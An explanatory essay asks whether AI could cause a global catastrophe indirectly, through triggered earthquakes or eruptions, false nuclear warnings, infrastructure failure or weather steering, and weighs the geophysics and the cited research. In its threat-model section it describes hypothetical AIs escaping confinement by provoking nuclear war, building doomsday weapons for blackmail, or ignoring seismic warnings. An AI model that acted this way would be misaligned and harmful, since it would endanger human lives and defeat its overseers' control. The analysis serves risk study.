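# Could AI cause a global catastrophe by indirect routes, from volcanoes to nuclear war and infrastructure failure?

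## What an indirect route is and where the idea comes from

Researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) ask whether an advanced system could cause a global disaster without any weapons of its own. It might disturb something already dangerous, such as a strained geological fault or a nuclear arsenal on alert, and the resulting earthquake or nuclear strikes would kill people. Whether that could happen depends partly on AI and partly on how rock and air behave, and how governments and engineers respond, after the AI has acted.

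Writers on the subject have never agreed on how bad an event must be to count as a global catastrophe. A workable threshold is the death of at least a tenth of humanity, which today means more than 800 million people. The Black Death may have killed that share of the people alive at the time, but the influenza pandemic of 1918 killed an estimated 3 to 6 percent. The claim that AI could cause human extinction is much stronger than the claim that it could cause a global catastrophe.

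Evidence for a global catastrophe does not establish extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, give the main reason: people live far apart and in very different circumstances, so some of them may be able to adapt even after an unprecedented disaster. Anyone who argues for extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would fail everywhere, and a very large death toll does not explain that. Medieval Europe lost between a quarter and a half of its people to the Black Death and its civilisation did not collapse. (A scientist at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, makes a similar case about AI in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*)

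An AI that designed a pathogen and released it, or sent out drones under its own command, would be taking a direct route. On an indirect route the harm comes from nature, from infrastructure or from other people's weapons, after something the AI did. One example of each kind:

- Natural hazard: an AI causes a fault that is close to slipping to slip, and the earthquake kills people.
- Climate: an AI in charge of a vast industrial operation changes the make-up of the atmosphere, and harvests fail.
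- Nuclear war: an AI passes a false warning of attack to a government, which launches its own missiles.
- Infrastructure: an AI shuts down the computers that run the power grid, and people die for want of clean water, heating and medicine.

None of these requires the AI to be hostile. The industrial AI might be doing exactly what its owners asked, and the false warning might be a mistake. The route would still be indirect if an AI seized control of a state's missiles and fired them itself, because humans had built the missiles and put them in place.

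### Six links

Every indirect route has to pass through the same six links.

1. An aim or an error. The AI has a goal that conflicts with human survival, or a malicious person directs it, or it gets something wrong.
2. Access to a physical system. A computer's output has to reach a valve, a drill or a warning screen, or else a person who will act on it.
3. A physical effect. The fault actually slips, or the grid actually goes down.
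4. Spread. Harm in one place becomes harm across the world, for instance through the upper atmosphere or through trade in food. (An "accumulative" catastrophe would get there differently, through many smaller harms that weaken society until a shock breaks it.)
5. Failure of human response. The people who could evacuate a region, disconnect a machine or disbelieve a warning do not do so in time.
6. Failure of recovery. Survivors cannot restore food, power and public order before deaths reach the threshold.

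Sienicki and Sienicki set out a very similar sequence and insist that each step needs its own argument, which is a demanding standard. If, for illustration, each link had an even chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would hold about one time in 64. In reality, one event can affect several links at once. For example, a long power failure is a physical effect that also cuts off the telephones and pumps responders would use. Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that blocking one route may leave others open.

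The clearest difference between catastrophe and extinction is in recovery. A tenth of humanity could die even if recovery were only slow, but extinction would require recovery to fail for every group of survivors, including people who grow their own food and never depended on the system that broke.

### Supplying energy and triggering its release

Some routes would require an AI to supply the destructive energy itself, while others would require only a trigger, a small input that releases energy already stored in a system close to failure. A skier who sets off an avalanche, for example, supplies almost none of its energy, because the snow stored that energy as it piled up on the slope.

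In 1968, Gordon MacDonald, an American geophysicist and member of President Johnson's Science Advisory Committee, based his essay "How to Wreck the Environment" on this distinction. The essay, reprinted in the record of a later Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing, *Weather Modification* (1974), was about war between states. MacDonald wrote that the key to what he called geophysical warfare was to find instabilities in the environment where adding a little energy would release vastly more.

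He looked for triggers because brute force seemed hopeless against the energies involved. He estimated that a single tornado funnel expends about 50 kilotons of energy, and that an Atlantic hurricane of moderate size may draw more than 1,000 megatons from the sea (a megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT). He put the strain energy released by all the world's earthquakes in a year at about 200 megatons. Even a passive scheme, such as darkening ice so that it absorbed more sunlight and melted, would need a million tons of material to cover a square 1,000 kilometres on a side with a coating one micron thick.

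So MacDonald surveyed the Earth's stores of energy. If a slab of sediment 1,000 kilometres long, ten kilometres wide and 100 metres thick dropped 100 metres at the edge of a continental shelf, it would release about 100 megatons of energy, part of which would go into a tsunami. His most ambitious case was the Antarctic ice sheet. A. T. Wilson had theorized that the sheet could grow thick enough to melt at its base and slide into the sea. MacDonald reasoned that heat released under the ice could start the slide and gravity would keep it going. At 100 metres a day, the centre of the sheet would reach the coast in forty years.

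MacDonald called Wilson's theory speculative. He also overestimated how much ice a nuclear explosion would melt. He wrote that one megaton would melt about 100 million tons, but melting ice takes roughly 334 kilojoules per kilogram, which gives a figure nearer 12 million tons. On his own account of the mechanism, the trigger would therefore need to be about eight times larger than he thought.

The essay also gives the Earth's axis as an example of a system that no one can trigger. Jules Verne had imagined tilting it with a giant projectile, and Senator Estes Kefauver later worried that a hydrogen bomb could shift it by ten degrees. MacDonald and a colleague, Walter Munk, calculated that a 100-megaton explosion would move it by less than a micron, because the bulge at the equator keeps the planet stable. The Earth's rotation holds plenty of energy, but the axis is far from a point of failure.

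A trigger therefore cannot release more energy than the system holds, and it does little if the system is far from failure. A fault on the verge of slipping would probably have slipped anyway, so triggering it mostly changes the date, and the same may be true of volcanoes. The total harm grows only if the event does more damage on the new date, or if the trigger brings together events that would otherwise have been spread over centuries.

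MacDonald found the idea plausible as a prediction about war because such attacks could be kept secret. Storms and droughts happen anyway, so a state could cause them for years while its victim blamed the weather. He thought this was unlikely to work for earthquakes set off at a distance. An AI could hide its role in the same way. If people think a disaster is natural, they will deal with the damage without looking for the cause, which makes their response more likely to fail.

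He was much less confident about the technology. He thought environmental weapons were highly unlikely to appeal to anyone in a direct military confrontation in the near future, and he called one of his own schemes, which would have used lightning to disturb brain activity, "admittedly far-fetched". He was writing about systems that might exist ten to fifty years later. That period ended in 2018, and rainmaking is still the only one of his proposed weapons that a state is known to have used against an enemy.

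### From military planning to a treaty

The idea is older than MacDonald's essay. After a huge earthquake struck Chile in 1960, military thinkers at NATO considered whether hydrogen bombs could trigger larger geophysical events, according to The Conversation's *The strange military origins of environmentalism*. NATO and similar organisations came to call this "environmental warfare", according to Distillations magazine's review of the historian Jacob Hamblin's book *Arming Mother Nature*.

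The idea became a diplomatic problem because the United States seeded clouds over Laos and North Vietnam during the Vietnam War. The Carnegie Council's *Environmental War* cites a Pentagon estimate that rainfall was in some instances 30 percent above average. In July 1973 the US Senate voted 82 to 10 to ask the government to seek a treaty against such methods. The Senate's draft covered earthquakes as well as weather, and defined earthquake modification as action whose purpose or effect is "the release of the strain energy instability within the solid rock layers". This is the same trigger that MacDonald described, and he testified for the resolution at the January 1974 hearing.

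The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in August 1975. The UN General Assembly approved the resulting convention in December 1976 by 96 votes to 8, with 30 abstentions, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*. States began signing the convention, usually known as ENMOD, in May 1977, and it entered into force in October 1978. It has 78 states parties.

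ENMOD covers techniques that change the Earth through "the deliberate manipulation of natural processes". A state breaks the ban only if its use of such a technique is hostile, damages another party to the treaty, and has effects that are at least one of widespread, long-lasting or severe. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross factsheet *1976 Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Hostile Use* (2026), "widespread" means several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" means months, or about a season. A global catastrophe would far exceed both thresholds. The negotiators also listed phenomena that such techniques might produce, including earthquakes, tsunamis and changes in climate or in the ozone layer. The list does not include volcanic eruptions, but it is open-ended.

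MacDonald told the senators that only rainfall modification existed, and only to a limited extent; he wanted a ban before other techniques were developed. The treaty is therefore not evidence that the weapons work. It also has a gap on AI, because its central promise is one that states make to each other, which does not cover an AI acting on nobody's orders. The nearest provision requires each party to prevent violations anywhere under its jurisdiction or control, and a government could perhaps use that as a basis for rules on private developers. Governments have shown little interest in revisiting the text. The last review conference met in 1992, and the ICRC notes that when the UN asked in 2013 about holding another, fewer than the required ten states said yes.

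### How the idea reached writing on AI

About fifty years after MacDonald's essay, Turchin and Denkenberger included indirect routes in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*. They sorted several dozen scenarios into a table with two axes.

The rows show the AI's level of power. Narrow AI is good at particular tasks. Young AI ranges from about human level to somewhat above it and has begun to improve itself. Mature AI has already taken control of the Earth. The columns show whose agency is involved: that of humans, that of the AI, a bad relationship between the two, the interaction of many agents, or no agency. Turchin and Denkenberger chose these axes because power roughly tracks time, so the row suggests how long people have to prepare, and because the column suggests whom a safeguard should target.

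Three entries bear on indirect routes.

| Entry | Level of AI | Whose agency |
|---|---|---|
| Accident in critical infrastructure | Narrow AI, already here | Human error |
| AI creates a catastrophic event to escape | Young AI, still confined by its makers | An AI whose aims conflict with human values |
| Doomsday weapon for global blackmail | Young AI, at the moment it turns on its makers | An AI that serves malevolent humans |

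The infrastructure entry covers hostile software as well as accidents. Turchin and Denkenberger have in mind software that contains some AI and adapts itself to many kinds of machine. Power, transport and food production increasingly cannot run without computers, so a large enough failure could bring famine and the collapse of technological civilisation. They compare civilisation to an animal, in which a very small intervention can kill every cell. This trigger argument is overstated, because human communities depend on shared systems to very different degrees, whereas an animal's cells all depend on one circulation. Turchin and Denkenberger are more cautious elsewhere in the paper. They judge that malicious software confined to one domain would not cause an extinction-level catastrophe, and that people might switch off the most vulnerable systems first if the threat grew gradually.

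The idea of a doomsday weapon comes from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, who imagined a device that could destroy everyone and whose owner would use it for blackmail. Nobody is known to have built one. The table assigns the weapon to an AI serving malevolent humans, but the text describes a young AI that builds it for itself to win power, and adds that even a benevolent AI might do so if it valued victory highly enough. Either way, the route is direct because the weapon is the AI's own. It belongs in the comparison because the blackmailer hopes never to use the device, and a catastrophe follows only if the threat fails.

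The closest match to an indirect route is the staged catastrophe, in which a confined AI might provoke a nuclear war so that its operators release it to help them fight. Turchin and Denkenberger expect that an AI that has already escaped would also have to use relatively simple means, and they name provoking a nuclear war as one of them. Such an AI would still be short of superintelligence (ability far beyond the best humans at nearly every cognitive task), and rival AIs might be only days behind it. Indirect routes may therefore suit a weak AI that is short of time better than a powerful one, which could perhaps take over without killing anybody.

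Turchin and Denkenberger's catalogue shows which combinations of power and agency someone can imagine, but not whether any of them would get through all six links. They leave the probabilities to future work. They also count only extinction or the end of civilisation, which is a higher bar than the loss of a tenth of humanity. The catalogue has no scenario in which an AI sets off an earthquake or an eruption. That possibility comes from MacDonald's line of thought, and its plausibility depends first on how faults and volcanoes fail.

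## Triggering volcanic eruptions and earthquakes

### How a super-eruption happens

A super-eruption ejects at least 1,000 cubic kilometres of material or, on a scale based on mass, at least 10¹⁵ kilograms (a trillion tonnes). No other underground hazard has a comparable chance of killing a tenth of humanity.

Most of the magma under a large volcano is "crystal mush", which EarthScope, a US geophysics organisation, describes as mostly solid crystals with some liquid in the spaces between them. The crystals touch and prop each other up, so the mush cannot flow. If hotter magma rises from below and melts enough of the crystals, the rest lose contact and float, and the mush becomes far less viscous and can move. *Magma accumulation at depths of prior rhyolite storage beneath Yellowstone Caldera* (Maguire, Schmandt and colleagues, 2022) cites estimates that this happens once liquid makes up somewhere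 between 35 and 50 percent of the mush.

For the magma to break out, the pressure in the chamber must also exceed the weight of the rock above it by enough to crack that rock. This excess, called overpressure, builds up as new magma arrives, as gas bubbles out of the melt, and because melt is lighter than the rock around it. When cracks reach the surface, the pressure falls, more gas comes out of solution (as when someone opens a bottle of fizzy water), and the froth rushes upward. The roof loses its support and sinks into the emptying chamber, leaving a basin called a caldera. Yellowstone's caldera, in the western United States, is more than 70 kilometres across.

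These conditions develop slowly and do not last. According to Maguire and colleagues, a mush can persist for 100,000 years or more, but the melt-rich zones that can erupt probably last less than 5,000 years.

Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, cites an estimate that a super-eruption has a 6 in 100,000 chance of occurring each year, which is about one every 17,000 years, or 0.6 percent per century. Other estimates are several times lower. At least four super-eruptions have occurred in the past 100,000 years. The largest, at Toba in Indonesia about 75,000 years ago, ejected ten times the minimum mass for a super-eruption.

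Most of the deaths would probably come from hunger. Ash would ruin crops over a large part of a continent, but it generally falls out of the air within days. Sulphur gas does more harm because it forms sulphate droplets in the stratosphere, which stay there for months or years, block sunlight and reduce rainfall. In *Possible Mitigation of Global Cooling due to Supervolcanic Eruption*, Xu, Ribar and colleagues (2023) cite estimates that a prehistoric Yellowstone eruption released about 100 times as much sulphur dioxide as Mount Pinatubo did in 1991. They expect cooling of roughly 1°C a year, lasting for years to decades.

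It is very uncertain how many people that would kill. Some climate models estimate that Toba cooled the climate by 8 to 17°C, and researchers once thought the eruption had nearly wiped out humanity. Later modelling, also reviewed by Baum, gives less than 4°C in the parts of Africa where people lived, and archaeologists have found evidence that hominins in India survived. But people then did not depend on global trade in grain, and Baum points out that nobody has studied how large an eruption would have to be to bring down a modern civilisation. A super-eruption could plausibly kill a tenth of humanity, but the case that it would cause extinction is weak.

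### The energy comparison

An AI could at most trigger a super-eruption, because it could not supply the energy for one. Magma releases around a million joules per kilogram as it cools and solidifies, so the 10¹⁵ kilograms in the smallest super-eruption carry roughly 10²¹ joules of heat. All the world's nuclear weapons together would yield roughly 10¹⁹ joules, or about 2,400 megatons, so even an AI that controlled every warhead would have only about one percent of that energy.

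An AI would also struggle to get a volcano ready to erupt if it wasn't already. Melting rock that is already at its melting point takes about 300,000 joules per kilogram. Raising 10¹⁵ kilograms of partly molten rock from 20 percent liquid to 40 percent would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ joules, even if all the energy went into melting crystals. That is about six times the energy of the world's nuclear arsenal.

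### Could anything set off Yellowstone?

DeMaria, in *Russian geologist thinks Vladimir Putin can trigger a super volcano in America*, reports that Konstantin Sivkov, who headed a Moscow institute called the Academy of Geopolitical Problems, suggested that Russia detonate nuclear weapons near Yellowstone to trigger an eruption. Sivkov thought a megaton-range weapon would be enough because he believed the volcano could explode at any moment.

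The US Geological Survey, which helps to monitor Yellowstone, gave such a plan "zero chance of working" (USGS, 2018), mainly because a powerful earthquake in 1959 changed the behaviour of some hot springs and geysers but did not make the volcano erupt. The magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck at Hebgen Lake, on the edge of the park, and the agency estimates that it released more energy than a two-megaton bomb. It happened about ten kilometres down, beside the magma body, so most of the energy went straight into the rock, whereas a bomb above ground would lose most of its energy to the air.

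The fault that caused the Hebgen Lake earthquake has produced at least three strong earthquakes in the past 15,000 years, which suggests a dozen or more since Yellowstone last erupted lava, 70,000 years ago. Further away, the Pacific Northwest may have had about 140 magnitude 9 earthquakes in those 70,000 years. USGS equates the largest earthquakes on record with nearly 2,000 megatons each. That looks high, since the usual formula gives 500 to 700 megatons for the magnitude 9 earthquake off Japan in 2011, but even 500 megatons is at least ten times the yield of the largest nuclear test.

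If an eruptible body of magma lasts less than 5,000 years, nearly all of the earthquakes in this record shook Yellowstone when it had no magma ready to erupt. They show that shaking does not set off the volcano in its usual state, but they are much weaker evidence about what shaking would do in the rare centuries when eruptible magma is present.

The state of the magma today therefore matters more than the number of past earthquakes. In 2018, USGS estimated that 5 to 15 percent of the magma was liquid. Maguire and colleagues raised that estimate to between 16 and 20 percent by modelling the whole seismic wave in more than 20 years of recordings. Their images could not resolve anything much smaller than 15 kilometres, so they warned that they might have missed melt-rich pockets of several hundred cubic kilometres.

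A later survey partly closed that gap. In *The progression of basaltic–rhyolitic melt storage at Yellowstone Caldera*, Bennington, Schultz and colleagues (2025) measured how well the ground conducts electricity, which tests for melt more directly than the speed of seismic waves does. They found separate reservoirs with low melt fractions and concluded that none was eruptible. The science magazine Eos reports that every reservoir was less than 20 percent liquid and that an eruption would need at least 40 percent. The largest reservoir could hold 388 to 489 cubic kilometres of melt, about as much as Yellowstone's smallest caldera-forming eruption expelled.

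Pressure in the reservoir is also low. Brandon Schmandt, who worked on the 2022 images, told Good Morning America that a gas-rich layer at the top of the reservoir seems to be venting efficiently through cracks.

Drilling disturbs a volcano less than a bomb would, but it has reached magma directly. In 2009, a geothermal project at Krafla, a volcano in Iceland, accidentally drilled into molten rhyolite about two kilometres down. Some of the magma entered the hole and froze into glass, but no eruption followed. Drillers elsewhere have also struck magma, with limited consequences. A borehole is tiny compared with a magma chamber, and sticky rhyolite tends to plug it. However, these few accidents involved relatively small magma bodies, so they don't show what would happen if someone drilled into a large one under high pressure.

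### A volcano that is already close to eruption

The best physical reason to take this route seriously is that a volcano with a large magma body may come close to erupting and still need an outside trigger. In the University of Nevada, Reno's *Ask the Professor*, the volcanologist Philipp Ruprecht explains that pressure is harder to build in a large magma body because it dissipates more easily.

Ruprecht describes two ways an earthquake might trigger an eruption. The shaking can break rock or loosen a fault, which releases the pressure. The earthquake can also relieve long-standing compression of the crust, opening fractures that had been held shut and letting magma rise through them. His best example is Cordón Caulle in Chile, which erupted within 48 hours of the magnitude 9.5 earthquake of 1960, the one that got NATO's planners thinking about hydrogen bombs. The timing suggests that the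 earthquake caused the eruption, but one case cannot prove it, and moving magma also causes earthquakes. Before Mount St. Helens erupted in 1980, magma was filling the volcano while earthquakes shook it. The earthquakes set off a landslide, and the eruption followed immediately.

The magma at both volcanoes must already have been close to erupting. Ruprecht thinks even a large earthquake would not make Yellowstone erupt "unless the volcano is about to blow anyway". Triggering an eruption early might also make it smaller, because less melt would have gathered.

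An AI that wanted to cause a super-eruption would therefore need a very large volcano that was already close to erupting on its own. Nobody has identified one, partly because volcanologists have not found every volcano capable of affecting the climate. But Maguire and colleagues expect that monitoring instruments would probably detect the events that begin to mobilise and concentrate magma, at least at a volcano as closely watched as Yellowstone.

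### Earthquakes and injected fluid

Humans already cause earthquakes, mostly by accident, when they pump fluid underground. The fluid raises the pressure in the rock's pores and pushes the two sides of a fault slightly apart. This reduces the friction between them, so the fault may slip.

McGarr (2014), in *Maximum magnitude earthquakes induced by fluid injection*, proposed a limit on how large these earthquakes can be:

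largest seismic moment = rigidity of the rock × volume of fluid injected

Seismic moment, the standard measure of an earthquake's size, is the rigidity of the rock multiplied by the area of the fault that slips and the average distance it slips. McGarr's limit on seismic moment also contains rigidity as a factor, so rigidity cancels out, and the area that slips times the average distance it slips cannot exceed the volume of fluid.

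A magnitude 7 earthquake has a moment of about 4 × 10¹⁹ newton-metres. With a typical rigidity of 3 × 10¹⁰ pascals, the limit implies that an earthquake this large would require at least 1.3 billion cubic metres of injected fluid. That volume equals the area of a fault 50 kilometres long and 20 kilometres deep multiplied by 1.3 metres of slip. A well that took in 2,000 cubic metres a day, a typical average when engineers open up rock for geothermal power, would need about 1,800 years to inject that much.

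McGarr assumed that the earthquakes stay within the rock that the fluid has weakened, and he warned that his result was not "an absolute physical limit". It would rule out causing earthquakes in secret only if it always held.

On 15 November 2017 an earthquake of about magnitude 5.5 hit Pohang, South Korea, injuring dozens of people and forcing more than 1,700 into emergency housing. A geothermal project on the edge of the city had been injecting water at high pressure to open up hot rock about four kilometres down. Science News' *Pumping water underground for power may have triggered South Korean quake* puts the total injected at 12,800 cubic metres. In Oklahoma, a magnitude 5.7 earthquake in 2011 followed the injection of some 20 million tons of wastewater. McGarr's formula, which estimates the largest earthquake an injection can trigger from the volume injected, fits the Oklahoma earthquake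 but greatly underestimates the one at Pohang.

| Case | Fluid injected (cubic metres) | Largest magnitude under McGarr's limit | Actual magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma, 2011 | about 20 million | 5.8 | 5.7 |
| Pohang, 2017 | 12,800 | 3.7 | 5.4 to 5.5 |
| Hypothetical magnitude 7 | 1.3 billion | 7.0 | – |

The Pohang earthquake exceeded the limit by nearly two magnitudes, so its seismic moment was several hundred times the limit. Kim and colleagues concluded in *Assessing whether the 2017 Mw 5.4 Pohang earthquake* (2018) that the water had gone directly into a fault zone that was already close to slipping. Ellsworth, Giardini and colleagues found in *Triggering of the Pohang, Korea, Earthquake (Mw 5.5)* (2019) that injection into one of the two wells had activated an unmapped fault, and Ellsworth told Stanford, his university, that there was "no doubt" about the cause.

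In *The 2017 Pohang, South Korea, Mw 5.4 main shock*, McGarr and Majer (2023) reply that the limit covers only "induced" earthquakes, which stay within the rock that the injection has disturbed. They distinguish these from "triggered" earthquakes, which run beyond that rock and release strain built up by the movement of the crust. They argue that the Pohang earthquake was either triggered or natural, and note that a natural earthquake of the same magnitude had struck 40 kilometres to the south, on the same fault system, 14 months earlier.

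A purely natural origin for the Pohang earthquake seems unlikely. The fault slipped between about two and six kilometres down, a range that includes the depth of the wells, while the earlier earthquake was centred at about 15 kilometres. McGarr and Majer attribute the difference to the hot rock, which is possible, but nearly every other published study attributes the earthquake to the injection. McGarr and Majer are right that the formula was never meant for triggered earthquakes. But that makes it far less useful as a guarantee, because an operator who does not know about a nearby fault cannot tell in advance whether a rupture will stop at the edge of the pressurised rock. The operator at Pohang had taken unusual care, spreading small injections over about 600 days and letting water back out after each phase.

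Yu, Eijsink and colleagues (2024), in *Role of critical stress in quantifying the magnitude of fluid-injection triggered earthquakes*, bring the missing factor into the formula. They multiply McGarr's limit by c/(1 − c), where c describes how much stress the fault already carries, as a fraction of the strength it loses when it slips. At c = 0.5 the result is McGarr's. At 0.9 it is nine times larger, and as c approaches 1 the limit disappears. To account for Pohang in this way, c would have to be above 0.99. (That is only a rough guide, because this version of the analysis assumes that slip stays within the pressurised zone.)

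Some seismologists doubt that the volume of fluid injected limits an earthquake's magnitude. They think more fluid causes more earthquakes, and the size of the largest is a matter of chance, as it is in nature. In a typical natural sequence, earthquakes become ten times rarer with each one-point increase in magnitude. At that rate, one in 10,000 of those above magnitude 3 would exceed magnitude 7 if a large enough fault lay within reach.

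So Pohang shows that a small volume of fluid can cause more than a small earthquake. But the energy came from the crust, and even the worst natural earthquakes fall far short of the threshold for a global catastrophe, so Pohang does not show that an AI could cause one this way. The deadliest earthquake on record, in Shaanxi, China, in 1556, killed perhaps 830,000 people, about a thousandth of the number that a global catastrophe would require today. An AI would have to set off hundreds of great earthquakes under crowded cities, each on a fault already close to slipping, or rely on one earthquake to start some other disaster.

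### Calming a volcano, and the risk of misuse

Some researchers have studied whether people could prevent a super-eruption. David Denkenberger, who also worked with Turchin on the catalogue of AI scenarios, and Robert Blair compiled 64 possible interventions. These include cooling or otherwise changing the magma, venting it, strengthening the rock above it, disrupting the plume and deliberately provoking a smaller eruption.

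Denkenberger and Blair's two preferred methods, building water dams over the magma chamber and spreading soil there, would both add weight. They calculated, to within a factor of ten, that one year of dam building or 15 years of spreading soil could delay an eruption by a century on average. The soil would be only about 25 centimetres deep and would add roughly 4 kilopascals of pressure, a twenty-fifth of atmospheric pressure. So little weight could delay an eruption by a century only if pressure in the chamber rises extremely slowly and steadily. If the pressure instead jumps every thousand years or so, when new magma arrives, the same average delay would make an eruption in the next few decades only about a tenth less likely.

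A team led by Brian Wilcox at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory proposed cooling Yellowstone. Engineers would drill eight kilometres down into the hot groundwater around the magma chamber and pump in cold water, which would carry away extra heat until the magma was too sticky to rise. BBC Science Focus' *How to stop a volcano* puts the cost at $3.5 billion and the cooling needed to stop an imminent eruption at 35 percent. Selling geothermal power might pay for much of the cost, but the work would take hundreds or even thousands of years. Wilcox called it "unlikely and even foolish" to try unless modelling had shown that the chance of triggering an eruption was almost zero.

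Mani, Cassidy and Sandberg (2023) argue in *The Ethics of Volcano Geoengineering* that past interventions, deliberate and accidental, show that people can reach a volcano's plumbing. They also argue that economic and political pressure may make such projects more common. The dangers they discuss include military use. In a conference abstract from the same year, Mani and colleagues judged the risks and uncertainties too great to justify intervening in the short term, but supported research into whether it could ever be safe.

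The worry about misuse is reasonable, because people who can provoke a small eruption already have a way to trigger one, and a project to vent a volcano would give its operators an innocent reason to drill there. But pressure builds slowly, which also limits what an attacker could do. If adding a layer of soil delays an eruption by a century, removing an equal weight might bring it forward by about a century, which is short compared with the more than 600,000 years between Yellowstone's caldera-forming eruptions. This knowledge would be dangerous mainly at a volcano already close to erupting, where it would also be most useful for preventing a disaster.

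### What AI would and would not add

An AI could help most with finding volcanoes and faults that are near failure. According to USGS, the imaging method behind the 2022 melt estimate became practical at regional scale only with recent advances in supercomputing, and a capable AI might extract more from the same recordings. But it would still need the recordings. The electrical survey of Yellowstone required more than 100 measuring stations inside the caldera and, by Schultz's estimate, two years of waiting for permits. Most volcanoes have far fewer instruments, and an AI could not work out the stress on a fault without measurements.

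AI could also help people avoid accidents. At Pohang, investigators later worked out from the small earthquakes around the well that the injections had activated a hidden fault. A system monitoring those earthquakes in real time might have warned the operator to stop. But an AI running a geothermal field could equally miss the warning, or deliberately ignore it, and cause a similar accident that harms people in the nearest city. Harm on that scale is a realistic concern and wouldn't require superintelligence.

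To trigger a super-eruption, an AI would have to find a suitable volcano, get drilling rigs or explosives to it, and act before volcanologists noticed signs of unrest. Intelligence might help with each of those tasks, but it would not melt the crystals in the magma or build up the pressure. At Yellowstone, the best-studied candidate, Schultz expects even a small eruption only on a geological timescale.

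## Steering the weather or an asteroid with small pushes

A small push can set off a volcano or a fault only if it is already close to failure. The atmosphere looks like an easier target because it is chaotic. Two almost identical states of the atmosphere drift apart faster and faster until they are no more alike than two random days in the same season. In principle, a planner could cause a storm weeks later with a push too small for anyone to notice, but any error in the planner's knowledge of the atmosphere grows in the same way.

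### How far ahead anyone can see

If errors double at a steady rate, the length of a useful forecast is:

useful horizon = error doubling time × log₂(tolerable error ÷ initial error)

Suppose, for illustration, that temperature errors double every two days, that the first measurements are off by 0.5°C, and that a forecast is useless once it is off by 8°C. The error reaches 8°C after four doublings, so the forecast is useful for eight days. Halving the initial error to 0.25°C extends the forecast by only two days. A 30-day forecast would need measurements accurate to about 0.0002°C, roughly 2,000 times better than the first set.

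*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) puts the practical limit of weather prediction at about ten days, after which a simulation does worse than a guess from historical averages. Errors also grow faster in the real atmosphere than in the formula, because errors the size of a single thundercloud can double within hours and then spread to larger scales.

The same arithmetic limits control. By the end of the useful horizon, the initial error has grown to the largest the planner can tolerate. A push grows at about the same rate, so to matter by then, it has to start about as large as the initial error. A smaller push needs longer to grow, and by then nobody can predict its effect. For example, lighting a bonfire probably changes next month's weather, but nobody can use one to choose between a drought and a flood.

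Better measurements therefore improve control more than prediction. Halving the initial error extends the forecast by only the time the error takes to double, but it halves the smallest push that has a large and predictable effect.

### Weather control in simulations

Early attempts to weaken hurricanes used chemicals. In September 1961 an aircraft dropped silver iodide into Hurricane Esther, and a second aircraft then measured less kinetic energy near the eyewall, the ring of storms around the eye. The US government followed up with Project Stormfury, which ran from 1962 to 1981 and never confirmed a reliable effect.

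In 2002 Ross Hoffman, an American atmospheric scientist, proposed that a series of small, well-chosen disturbances might steer the weather, because the atmosphere is chaotic and therefore very sensitive to small changes. *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (Sawada, Minamide and colleagues, 2025) points out that most simulations of weather control compare a storm with and without an intervention as if the planner could predict the undisturbed storm perfectly, for longer than anyone can predict a real one.

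Miyoshi and Sun (2021), in *Control Simulation Experiment with the Lorenz's Butterfly Attractor*, designed a fairer test. They used three equations whose solution traces a butterfly shape, circling one wing for a while and then flipping unpredictably to the other. One simulation stood in for nature, and the controller had to forecast its behavior from only imperfect observations. Whenever a forecast showed a flip coming, the controller gave the simulated nature a tiny push. This kept the system on one wing at least 80 percent of the time, according to ThatsMaths' *Can We Control the Weather?* (2022). Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023), in *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, then used small pushes to avoid extreme events in a somewhat larger toy system.

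Sawada and colleagues applied the method to a realistic weather model. They simulated an idealised tropical cyclone and let the controller remove water vapour near the sea surface once an hour for three days, using forecasts for only the next hour. They aimed only to raise the pressure at the storm's centre from about 955 to 960 hectopascals. This worked in five of six experiments, all but the one that confined the changes to the fewest places. Interventions were most useful about 250 kilometres from the centre.

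Each hourly intervention could cover less than 1,000 square kilometres, which is small compared with the roughly 100,000 that an earlier study of cooling the ocean had needed. But drying the lowest 500 metres of air by half a gram per kilogram over 1,000 square kilometres still means removing about 300,000 tonnes of water in an hour. The controller also had measurements of wind, humidity and temperature every ten kilometres, far better than any available over a real ocean, and its forecasts used the same model that generated the storm. Sawada and colleagues say they were not trying to show that cyclones are controllable.

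### Japan's programme and the real atmosphere

The largest effort to turn this into technology is Moonshot Goal 8, a Japanese government programme that began in 2022 and aims to control typhoons and torrential rain by 2050. Its leaders report promising simulations of reduced peak rainfall, but they found typhoons too large and well organised to alter easily by human means (Miyoshi, Nakazawa and colleagues, 2025, *The fourth-year overview of Japan's Moonshot Goal 8 R&D program*).

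One project in the programme tries to make rain fall over the sea before it reaches land. *Artificial generation of upstream maritime heavy rains to govern intense-rain-induced disasters* (Japan Science and Technology Agency, 2026) reports that, in one simulation, offshore structures that slow the wind cut heavy rainfall by 5 to 8 percent. In another, of a storm that hit Kyushu in August 2021, they cut total rain in the target area by about 20 percent. The researchers estimate that suitable conditions occur about four times a year in that part of Japan.

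They have also dropped the idea of heating the air with microwaves. A one-megawatt emitter could in theory warm the air just above it by about 1°C an hour, which is comparable to the heating inside a storm cloud. But a kilometre away the beam would be only about 40 metres wide, and a storm cloud can be several kilometres across.

Nobody in the project has yet reduced a real storm. In the winter of 2025–26, the team flew a preliminary cloud-seeding mission over Toyama Bay. JST reports practical lessons about coordinating aircraft and choosing clouds, but does not claim that the mission changed the rainfall. The team plans a second winter experiment, then weather-control experiments around 2030. In *目標8* ("Goal 8"), the programme's director, Miyoshi (2026), says that complete prediction is impossible, so any intervention must at least not increase the damage. He also notes that the programme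 started with systems of a few dozen variables and has to extend its methods to millions or more.

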